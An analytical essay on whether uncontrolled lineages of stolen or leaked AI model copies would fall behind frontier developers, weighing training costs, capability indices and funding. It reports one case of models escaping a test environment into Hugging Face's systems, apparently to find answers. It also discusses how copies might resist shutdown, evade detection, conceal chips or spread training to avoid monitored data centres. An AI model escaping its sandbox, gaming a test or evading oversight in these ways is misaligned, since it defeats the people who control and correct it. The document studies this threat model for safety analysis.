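# Do rogue AI copies that cannot pay for frontier training fall behind?

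## What is a rogue AI lineage, and why might it fall behind?

A rogue AI lineage is a succession of AI copies and their modified descendants that no person or organisation controls. It could start from a stolen model, a leaked one, or one that anyone can download. Writers on AI safety worry about such a lineage partly because it would have no owner to switch it off. The incumbents, meaning the companies that train the strongest models and own or rent the data centres to do so, release better models every few months, so a lineage that began level with the best AI of its day would soon be competing with stronger systems. Some writers conclude that rogue copies must fall steadily behind and stop mattering much. Others expect them to keep up by means cheaper than training, or to do damage even while they are less capable.

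### Why a copy costs so little

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine what it writes in response to any text. Training sets these weights. In the first large stage of training, a developer runs trillions of words through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until it predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) well. Further training turns this base model into an assistant or an agent that can operate a computer. Running the finished model is called inference. During inference, the weights don't change, and the hardware works through them once for each token the model produces.

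Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can run it, and running it takes surprisingly little hardware. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on whether governments could still restrain AI development, estimates that training a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation. It estimates that running the same model takes only a few. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives tens of thousands of GPUs for training and a few dozen for each running instance. The difference between a few and a few dozen would matter to anyone trying to hide the machines, but on either estimate training takes hundreds or thousands of times as many chips as running one instance.

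A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, while running it takes about two per weight for each token it writes. Training on ten trillion tokens therefore uses as much computation as writing thirty trillion. A single copy producing fifty tokens a second would take about 19,000 years to write that many. The rule leaves out failed runs, experiments and the later stages of training, which only the developer paid for.

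So stealing a model's weights provides the product of training but not the means to train again. The weights are easy to store, since Barnett puts the size of the top open-weight models, which anyone may download, at around one terabyte, small enough for a consumer hard drive. Smaller models are cheaper to run. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, used open-weight models that need a single GPU, which rents for one to two dollars an hour. But the file doesn't come with the data centre, the training data, the notes on what failed, or the people who would know what to try next.

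The low cost of running a model also helps the developer that trained it, probably more than it helps a lineage that stole it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that the chips used to train a model can run copies of it as soon as training ends, and cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that these copies would number in the "millions". A lineage on scavenged hardware might begin with a handful. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* adds that if a model's performance depends on heavy computation during use, each copy needs more hardware. In Forethought's example, a hundredfold increase in that computation cuts the number of tasks a new model can take on at once by 99 per cent. A lineage could therefore have the weights of a very strong model but too few chips to run it at its best.

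### What belongs to a lineage

The idea predates the current models. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment and colleagues (2023) described "autonomous replication and adaptation", which covers the ability to make money, install one's own weights on new systems and improve oneself. They deliberately did not require the AI to be able to escape from its developer, so that the threshold would still be meaningful if the model were leaked or stolen. They also suggested that large numbers of copies, given years of running time, might multiply, speed themselves up, adjust their own weights, write better software for themselves and "possibly train more advanced successors". The remaining dispute is about how much of this a lineage could do.

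Copies that differ from one another would also undergo selection. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that those better at evading detection, making money or resisting interference would displace the rest. This could improve a lineage without anyone planning it. But exact copies don't vary, so the differences would have to come from altered weights, instructions, memories or software. And selection favors survival, which is only loosely connected to ability in mathematics or research.

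In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) measure a population by its number of active AI systems, not machines or files. Weights stored on a disk count only once they become a running system that can help add others, and a controlling agent and its internal helpers count as one system. A program that a criminal launches and can still stop is not rogue in the sense used here, though it may become rogue if the criminal loses control of it.

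*Personality Self-Replicators* describes a borderline case in which agents consist of a few text files and run on whatever outside model they can access. Such agents can spread without having any model weights. They would not become outdated as a stolen model does, since a better model running the same text files makes a better agent, but they depend on whoever runs that model for access.

### The argument for falling behind

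Set out as premises, the case runs like this:

1. A model's capability comes mostly from the computation spent on training it and from the research that makes this computation go further.
2. Training and research both cost a great deal of money and need data centres.
3. A lineage in hiding has little of either.
4. The incumbents keep training better models.

If all four hold, the lineage lags behind the frontier, and the lag grows.

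Turchin argues in *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* that an escaped AI is "just another AI startup with additional burdens", because it has to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and each task interferes with the others. Large training runs and growing stocks of money and hardware would make it easier to detect, and gathering resources would take time away from improving itself. It could alternate between hiding and training, but it would then improve more slowly than an AI with open access to computation, and other AI projects would keep advancing in the meantime.

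One reader objected that secret training runs are easy, since nobody outside small laboratories such as SSI or Thinking Machines knows the details of their runs. Turchin partly conceded the point but replied that whoever provides the data centres presumably knows who the customer is. That seems right as far as it goes, because those laboratories keep their methods secret but operate as known companies, while a lineage would have to conceal that it is the customer. Barnett adds that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. The number of chips elsewhere is rising, however, and the comparison with start-ups is imperfect, because a start-up pays for its computers and a lineage might steal the use of them. Theft would lower the bill, but it wouldn't obviously provide tens of thousands of chips working together for months without anyone noticing.

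### The argument against

The opposing case has four premises of its own:

1. Training methods spread beyond the companies that invent them.
2. The cost of reaching any given level of capability falls.
3. A lineage can copy or download a stronger model that somebody else trained.
4. Serious harm may not require a model at the frontier.

If these hold, the lag may stay within bounds, and a lineage may be dangerous even where it does not.

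Charbel-Raphaël and Epiphanie (2024) write in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that open-source developers are "a bit behind on compute but not that behind on techniques". If data or technique turns out to be the bottleneck, a shortage of chips would not protect anyone. Barnett reports that frontier companies and smaller groups still publish research on distributed training, which splits one training run across many smaller clusters and would make training less dependent on large data centres.

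Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that occupies 30,000 GPUs today would therefore need between 500 and 10,000 a year from now. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says that the dollar cost of using models to reach a given capability level also drops rapidly. These declines support the sceptics less than they seem to, because they bring older capabilities within reach of a small actor while incumbents apply the same savings, usually earlier, to far larger machines. A lineage could improve steadily in this way and still trail by as much as before.

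Downloading is a more serious challenge because it avoids the cost of training entirely. The lineage's progress then depends on what other people publish or fail to guard.

A rogue lineage that cannot train a new frontier model could partly compensate in several ways. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a comparatively small amount of data. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working. In-context learning improves a model's performance on a task through text in the prompt, without changing its weights. All of these cost far less than a frontier training run, but how much of the difference they can make up is an open question.

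### Existence, growth and importance

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that the lag exists, that it grows, and that it matters.

It is hard to dispute that rogue copies would lag. Thieves who took a company's newest unreleased model might for a few weeks have a better model than any the public could buy, but the next release would put them behind.

Whether a rogue lineage falls further behind the frontier depends on how the gap is measured. Capability lag here means the number of months since the frontier was at a given model's current level. Suppose the length of task AI agents can complete doubles every four months, roughly the pace Air and colleagues cite, and a lineage stays exactly twelve months behind. The frontier can then always handle tasks eight times as long. If the frontier handles eight-hour tasks today and the lineage handles one-hour tasks,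 then a year later the frontier handles 64-hour tasks and the lineage handles eight-hour tasks. The lag is still twelve months and the ratio is still eight, but the difference has grown from seven hours to 56.

The lag matters for a copy that supports itself by selling work, because customers can rent better models instead. It matters less when the copy attacks a computer system that nobody has updated in years, because success then depends on the copy's absolute ability. In the comments under *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, one side pictured rogue agents "constantly fighting off" human efforts to detect them and shut them down. The reply granted that defences would slow them a lot, but held that an agent with no goal except cloning itself only needs to cover its own costs. That is much easier than keeping pace with the incumbents, though stronger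 competitors could make it harder.

The two lists of premises therefore conflict less than they appear to. The argument that a rogue lineage will fall behind doesn't show that it will be harmless, because that also depends on how well defenders use their better models. And the fact that a lagging lineage could still do harm is not evidence that it is catching up.

### What stands in for evidence

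No one has observed a rogue lineage over time. The nearest case came in July 2026, when OpenAI set unreleased models a hacking challenge. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the models broke out of the test environment and got into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the test's answers. The incident did not produce an independent line of copies. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, which had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations by the end of 2025. Over two years, however, the models' measured ability to replicate had risen from 5 to 60 per cent.

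The rest of the evidence is indirect. The longest record of how far poorer competitors trail richer ones comes from developers of open-weight models. These developers have staff, contracts and lawful access to data centres, so a rogue lineage training its own models would probably do worse. If the lineage downloaded their models instead, its lag would be almost the same as theirs. Leaked models show what outsiders can do with weights they could never have trained, but those outsiders are people, and nobody is hunting them. In a controlled experiment by Air and colleagues, open-weight models copied themselves between deliberately weak test machines. Such experiments run for hours and test whether models can spread, not whether they can keep up.

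Growth models are the most abstract of the substitutes. Crawley and Tanaka treat a population of N cooperating AI systems by the equation

τ dN/dt = N [κ p(N) − μ]

where τ is the average length of one joint attempt to add members, p(N) is the chance that the attempt succeeds, κ is the number of new systems per existing one after a success, and μ is the fraction that the population loses in the meantime through shutdown, detection or lack of funds. The population grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ. To take invented numbers, if a success adds one system for every two and a tenth of the population disappears during each attempt, the copies must succeed more than 20 per cent of the time. Double the losses and the figure is 40 per cent. Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not offer it for precise prediction. It also holds the skill of each system and the rate of loss constant, whereas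 much of the argument about falling behind is over whether stronger incumbents would push that rate of loss up year after year.

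## How fast does an unchanged copy lose ground?

In the simplest rogue lineage, somebody steals a model's weights, copies run on them, and nothing changes the copies afterwards. How quickly such a copy loses ground depends partly on whether you measure the gap in months or in points on a capability scale.

An unchanged copy's capability lag, measured in months, grows by one month every month, whatever the incumbents do. The gap in points depends on how much the incumbents improve in that time. If they all stopped training for half a year, the copy would end the pause six months further behind, but the gap in points would stay the same.

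Once a lineage improves, its gap in points and its lag in months can move in opposite directions. Suppose the frontier gains 14 points a year and a lineage trails by 14 points, or twelve months. The frontier then speeds up to 28 points a year, and some time later the lineage trails by 21 points, or nine months.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The points in this section come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, in which Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). No single benchmark lasts long enough to compare models years apart, because the best models eventually get nearly everything right. Epoch therefore borrows item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI sets it out, each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the model's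 expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The benchmark's slope determines how fast scores rise with capability around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, are about equally difficult but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

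Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks in its index, which would make some models look better than they are. It also re-estimates every score when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly although the model hasn't changed. A single score also hides differences between a model's abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 167.

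### How METR's time horizon works

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the time a task takes a skilled person. It pays people to attempt each task and takes the average (geometric mean) of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then gets six attempts at every task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its results gives it a one-in-two chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent can run unattended, and the agent usually finishes faster than a person would.

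The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. But METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

The measure is least reliable at the longest time horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR therefore warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. In March 2026, it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

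Even lower values are uncertain, because they depend on uncertain estimates of how long the tasks take humans. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this could cut frontier models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but their doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. We can therefore trust the growth rate more than any one model's horizon.

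Equal multiples of the time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

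### GPT-5 after thirteen months

Suppose thieves copied GPT-5 on its release day, 7 August 2025, and kept it running unchanged. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Astra scores 167 in one edition of Epoch's index, and Lee gives 166. The copy would have fallen 16 or 17 points behind in just under thirteen months.

Under the formula, a 17-point gap means that on a test where Astra scores 50 per cent, the copy should score about 3 per cent if the test has ARC-AGI's slope and about 20 per cent if it has WeirdML's. The copy would fail most of the hardest work at the frontier but could still do some of it.

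Thirteen months is also the longer of two defensible counts of the lag. The other is nine and a half months, counted from 18 November 2025, when Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro, the first model clearly ahead of GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153 in Epoch AI's table, which uses data from 1 September 2026.

Time horizons make the comparison harder, partly because METR enlarged its task suite. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. *How to game the METR plot* points out that this suite had only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours. The enlarged suite gave 214 minutes in January 2026, before METR corrected an error in its fitting. Mythos Preview's "at least 16 hours" also comes from the enlarged suite, so the closest like-for-like comparison is with the 214-minute figure, which gives a ratio of at least about 4.5. Using GPT-5's original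 figure would raise the ratio to about seven, but part of that increase comes from the change of test. Both ratios are for Mythos Preview, not Astra.

Astra's ECI score can be roughly converted into a METR time horizon. When Epoch launched the ECI, it observed that five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 would then be 3.4 doublings, or a little over a tenfold increase. Doubling every four months over the 13 months between the two models gives a nine- to tenfold increase. Multiplying GPT-5's two horizons by these factors gives Astra a horizon of between 22 and 38 hours, which is beyond the range METR trusted on that suite. The agreement between the two methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both rules summarise much the same model releases.

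METR has since published results from longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Horizons from the new tasks can be compared with GPT-5's only if METR has also run GPT-5 on them. The new results also suggest that the gap may depend on the type of work. METR asked models to design evaluations for its own researchers, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the newest models still fail at work like that, an old copy has lost less ground there than in programming.

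In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a broader version of this objection. He uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real research tasks are messier than METR's, and that the tasks AI can handle there are much shorter. He also reports that the length of task AI could complete at an 80 per cent success rate inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A tenfold gap on METR's tasks may therefore be much smaller in ordinary work. But Naam's evidence covers only a few months at companies that chose what to publish, and it doesn't include a frozen copy of GPT-5 doing the same jobs.

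### Has the frontier's pace been steady?

On the public record, frontier models have improved at a steady rate since late 2024. Epoch fitted a straight line to the 13 record-setting reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer) released between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year, close to Epoch's previous estimate of about 15. The rate for earlier kinds of model was 6. At 14 or 15 points a year, an unchanged copy loses a little over one point a month.

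The line puts the frontier at 165.3 on the day Astra appeared, with a 90 per cent prediction range of roughly 162 to 171, so Astra landed a point or two above the line. Extended to the end of December 2026, the line reaches about 170, with a range of 166 to 176. At 170, the frontier would be 20 points ahead of the GPT-5 copy. Newer models have appeared since Astra. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That index uses its own scale, so its scores can't be used to extend the ECI series.

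METR found faster progress inside one company, Anthropic, after examining its internal data for eleven weeks, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The calculation includes models that Anthropic had not released. Including them matters because someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, as thezvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

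Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's warning that the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, that the index covers work that is easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. One company's acceleration also may not hold for the others. But if the whole frontier went from 14 points a year to 28, a frozen copy would lose 17 points in about seven months, instead of more than fourteen at the old pace. The frontier also includes unreleased models, so a gap measured against public models may be too small.

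### When a free download caught up

The stolen GPT-5 also lost its lead over open-weight models, which are free to download, in the spring of 2026. On the day of the theft, it scored about five points higher than the best open-weight model in Epoch's table, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 at just under 145. The table below gives the scores of the models closest to the crossover in two editions of Epoch's index, with uncertainty intervals in brackets.

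| Model | Release date | ECI, May 2026 edition | ECI, September 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) | 148.2 (146.7–149.4) |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 (147.6–157.1) | 150.9 (149.3–152.0) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 (148.4–159.3) | 151.0 (149.4–152.6) |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | – | 152.0 (150.2–154.0) |

GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, reaches GPT-5's score of 150 in the later edition and just misses it in the earlier one. Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot, also Chinese, passes that score in both, so 20 April 2026 is the best single date for when freely downloadable models caught up. From about then, eight and a half months after the theft, the stolen weights had no advantage in general capability over a free download. GLM-5.2 is the first of these models whose whole interval lies above 150, so a stricter test would give ten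 months. The wide intervals in the May edition could also support an earlier date under a looser test, with Kimi K2.5 catching up in January.

The date may be later than this. Epoch AI notes evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public tests. An open-weight model that ties with GPT-5 on the index may therefore be slightly weaker on unfamiliar work. The stolen model could also keep an edge in some speciality that doesn't show up in a general score.

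The copy worked as well as before, but after April 2026 anyone could get models that were just as good, so it was no longer worth stealing. A lineage that still ran it could have switched to one of those models.

### Losing ground without losing ability

An unchanged copy can fall behind newer models without becoming less capable, because its weights don't degrade. If a copy of GPT-5 completed half of a set of two-hour programming tasks in August 2025, it will complete about half of the same set today, given the same hardware and the same software around it.

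The world around the copy changes, however. Its weights contain nothing about what happened after training stopped, such as new versions of programming libraries, flaws found and fixed since then, or a company's change of name. The copy may write code for an interface that no longer exists. Websites change their layouts and administrators install updates, so a procedure that worked in 2025 can fail in 2026 even though the model carries it out just as well. A copy that can read current documentation will make up some of this loss, and it may even gain overall if cheaper chips let it run more instances.

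A frozen copy can thus do worse because competitors improve or because its knowledge goes out of date. The ECI captures only the first effect. If the incumbents paused, the gap in points would stop growing, but the copy's knowledge would still become more outdated, because its training data is fixed and other people would keep changing their software.

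## Could a rogue lineage train its own successor?

An unchanged copy falls a month further behind every month. The direct remedy would be to train a better model from scratch, as the incumbents do, but a lineage would first need the money to do so.

### The price of one run

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run of known size, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Rental prices for AI computing usually refer to the H100, an Nvidia chip that can do at most 989 trillion operations a second in the number format common in training. During training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so 400 trillion useful operations a second is a fair, slightly generous estimate. At that speed, the Grok 4 run would take 1.25 trillion seconds on a single chip, or about 350 million GPU-hours.

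An H100 rents for an average of $2.82 an hour across the cloud market, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, so the run would cost about $980 million. Customers who signed one-year contracts in March 2026 paid $2.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which would lower the cost to about $820 million. Renting without a contract costs more. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius set its on-demand price at $4.50 from 1 October 2026. At that price, the run would cost nearly $1.6 billion.

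Using the chips less efficiently would raise all of these figures. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that Chinese developers get between 15 and 35 per cent of the chip's peak speed in the main stage of training, compared with the 40 per cent assumed above. They assume even lower percentages for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. At 15 per cent, the cost at the index price would be $2.6 billion.

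Grok 4 dates from July 2025. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that a newer frontier model from 2026, "probably Mythos 5", took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. This is an outsider's guess about Anthropic's private figures, but if it's right, matching the current frontier would cost about $2.5 billion.

A lineage with few chips can't make up for the shortage by training longer. A thousand H100s would need 40 years for the Grok 4 run, and waiting for better methods would be quicker. If those methods cut the computation needed to a third of its previous level each year, the lineage would finish soonest by waiting about three years and five months, then training for eleven months. In general, when the computation needed falls by a factor of *a* each year, a run longer than 1/ln *a* years would finish sooner if it started later. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile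 run is about nine months. Finishing the Grok 4 run in that time would take about 53,000 H100s.

The final training run is also the smaller part of the expense. Before it, developers train trial models, generate data and test ideas, most of which fail. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6 per cent went on the final runs of released models. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. If those shares held for a $980 million run, the whole programme would cost between $4.3 billion and $10 billion.

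A lineage that copied a published recipe could skip some of the experiments. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to do this, and so to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and data from three companies, with wide error bars, can't settle the question. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI doubts that copying removes the cost of experiments. So $980 million is close to the minimum cost of reproducing Grok 4 with the methods of its day, assuming nothing goes wrong.

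Incumbents can afford such sums every year. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models, out of an estimated $9.7 billion in expenses for 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

### Paying for it

Nobody has data on what a rogue lineage earns, so this estimate assumes that each copy runs on one GPU and earns a dollar an hour more than the GPU costs. To pay for the $980 million run within a year, the lineage would need 112,000 copies working around the clock. Paying for the experiments as well would take between 500,000 and 1.2 million. At a profit of ten dollars an hour, it would need a tenth as many copies, but even the 11,000 needed for the run alone would be a large business, and they would have to find constant work and avoid getting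 caught.

The lineage may struggle to keep earning even a dollar an hour. Its work is scarce only while the stolen model is better than any open-weight model. Once an open-weight model is as good, anybody can rent the same GPU, offer the same work and undercut the lineage until the price barely covers the rent. An open-weight model matched GPT-5 about eight and a half months after its release. Crime doesn't face this kind of price competition, but criminal income on this scale would attract investigators.

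Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, argue that counting money this way leaves out a rogue system's main asset, its own value as intellectual property. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can match people at most kinds of work.) They imagine a company, Alpha, that spends a trillion dollars to create an AI called Alice, which copies itself onto the internet. Alpha starts with between a hundred and a million times Alice's resources, so Alice appears to have no chance.

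Xu and Shulman's analogy is an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. They calculate that the employee would need 13 years to catch up even with twice the fund's growth rate. One reader pointed out that this is far too short if the money only earns investment returns, because at 10 per cent a year against the fund's 5, catching up would take nearly two centuries. But Xu and Shulman argue that the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, and so may leave with closer to a tenth of its value than a ten-thousandth. Alice similarly has its own weights, which a competitor would pay for.

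Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on the model is worth one to three times what it cost to train. They base this on a suggestion by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that if the return were much higher, somebody would have trained a slightly weaker model earlier and taken the profit. They then assume that a second company, Beta, buys the weights, that competition halves the total profit, and that Beta wins between 10 and 50 per cent of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. The upper figure seems to leave out the halving, which would reduce it to $750 billion. Even the lower figure is 5 per cent of the cost of training.

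If a present-day model cost between $4.3 billion and $10 billion to develop, the same proportions would make its weights worth between about $200 million and $7.5 billion to a buyer. Most prices in that range would cover a training run the size of Grok 4's, so the arithmetic alone does not rule out the argument.

It has other weaknesses. Another reader, Ben Pace, objected that competition between two sellers can cut profits by much more than half, because each can undercut the other until the price reaches the cost of production. Xu was unsure but agreed that perfect competition would push the price down to the cost of supplying one more customer, which is very low for software. The weights also lose their value once free models match them. And a buyer can copy the file, so the lineage could probably sell it at full price only once.

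After a sale, Beta might use the weights, or the lineage's help, to train a stronger model of its own in its data centre. Unless that model also escaped or Beta lost control of it, the lineage would have helped create another competitor and would still need a successor.

Some of Xu and Shulman's readers rejected the comparison of resources altogether. Donald Hobson argued that companies can lose assets to sabotage or theft, so an AI need not build up wealth slowly through investment. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed to the conquistadors, who defeated far richer opponents. These objections are strongest for an AI much smarter than everyone around it. They are weaker for a lineage running on old weights, because its opponents have better models.

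### Spreading the run over the internet

Distributed training would let a lineage avoid the large data centres that governments can watch, but as Barnett notes, the run would still take a lot of computation. The lineage would need the same 53,000 chips, spread across more sites, and it would need more if the connections between sites slowed the chips down.

The connections between sites are a problem because all the sites must train the same model. In the simplest arrangement, each site uses its own share of the text to calculate how the weights should change. The sites then average their results and start the next step from the same weights. Each set of changes is about as large as the weights, roughly a terabyte for the biggest open-weight models. Sending a terabyte over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 2.2 hours, so the transfers alone would take more than 12 years in a run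 of 50,000 steps.

Better methods greatly reduce the traffic. If each site takes 500 steps on its own before exchanging results, the 12 years fall to about nine days, and compression can reduce that further. But the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so some of their work is wasted.

Memory is the other obstacle. A terabyte of weights fills thirteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each, and training needs several times as much memory for intermediate results. To train a model that size, each site would need dozens of chips, or several sites would have to split one copy and exchange data constantly. Scattered single machines that can each run a small model would not be enough. Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for unusual data transfers, though competent opponents might evade the providers' checks.

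Hiding the chips is conceivable. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), so official controls can miss many more than 53,000 chips. But a lineage would still need people to install, power and repair the chips, so it would have to hire them or take over machines that others maintain.

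### Why cheaper training helps the leaders too

Training gets cheaper every year, so a run that is unaffordable today may become affordable later. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) examine how falling costs affect the gap between rich and poor developers. They track how much performance a dollar of training buys, which rises when either chips or methods improve. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

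"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" describes two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a higher level of performance, for the leaders as much as for anyone else. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to reach, and one developer has $1 billion while another has $100 million. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the poorer developer can reach the capability, but the richer one can now train a model that would previously have cost $10 billion.

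The leader's advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Computers were already recognising handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so more computation could add little. If some of a lineage's work is like this, it can catch up on those tasks while trailing on all others. Pilz and colleagues describe contests such as high-speed trading as the opposite case, since a very small advantage can decide who gets the profit.

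Their basic model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone has the same access to new methods, and that developers use only the models they train themselves. They acknowledge that the first two assumptions understate the gap, because the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their advances secret. The third assumption leaves out one way the gap can close, since a developer that releases its weights gives everyone the finished model.

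### How long until its own training pays?

Pilz and colleagues' two effects can be turned into a calculation of the lag. Let the computation in the incumbents' largest run grow by a factor of c each year, and let better methods cut the computation needed for any given level of capability by a factor of a each year. At the time of the theft, the frontier run uses C₀, while the lineage can afford C₀/k and never gets more. After t years, its best home-trained model has a lag of L years, where

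C₀ c^(t−L) / a^L = C₀ / k

The left side takes the computation that the frontier used L years ago and reduces it by L years of better methods. The right side is what the lineage can afford. Solving for the lag gives

L = (ln k + t ln c) / ln(ca)

The unchanged stolen weights lag by exactly t years. The lineage's own training first matches them when L = t, which happens after ln k / ln a years. From then on, the lag of its best model grows by 1 − ln a / ln(ca) years per year.

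If k = 1,000, the lineage trains with a thousandth of the Grok 4 run's computation, or 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That costs about $980,000 at the index price and would take 53 H100s nine months. A moderately successful lineage might be able to afford this, though the figure excludes experiments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in training computation for the largest models at about fivefold a year (c = 5), and the yearly gain in efficiency (a) at between twofold and sixfold. With a = 3, the lineage could first train a model as good as the one it stole after 6.3 years. With a = 6, it could do so after 3.9 years.

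Until then, training from scratch would give the lineage a worse model than the one it already has, so its computing power would be better used to improve the stolen weights. After that, training from scratch helps, but never enough to catch up. With a = 3, the lag grows by about seven months a year, and ten years after the theft the lineage is eight and a half years behind.

The 6.3 years the lineage would need to recreate the stolen model depends only on its budget and how fast training methods improve, because the model is a fixed target. It doesn't depend on c, the growth rate of the incumbents' spending. If the incumbents stopped enlarging their training runs but kept publishing better methods, the lineage would recreate the model no sooner, but it would be less far behind when it did.

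A lineage whose computing power also grew c-fold a year would do much better. Its own models would stay ln k / ln(ca) years behind the frontier, which is 2.6 years for a = 3 and 2.0 years for a = 6. But its first training run cost about $1 million, and one four years later would cost $625 million at constant prices. A lineage that grew this much would effectively be an incumbent, and it would have to grow that large without anyone cutting off its access to chips.

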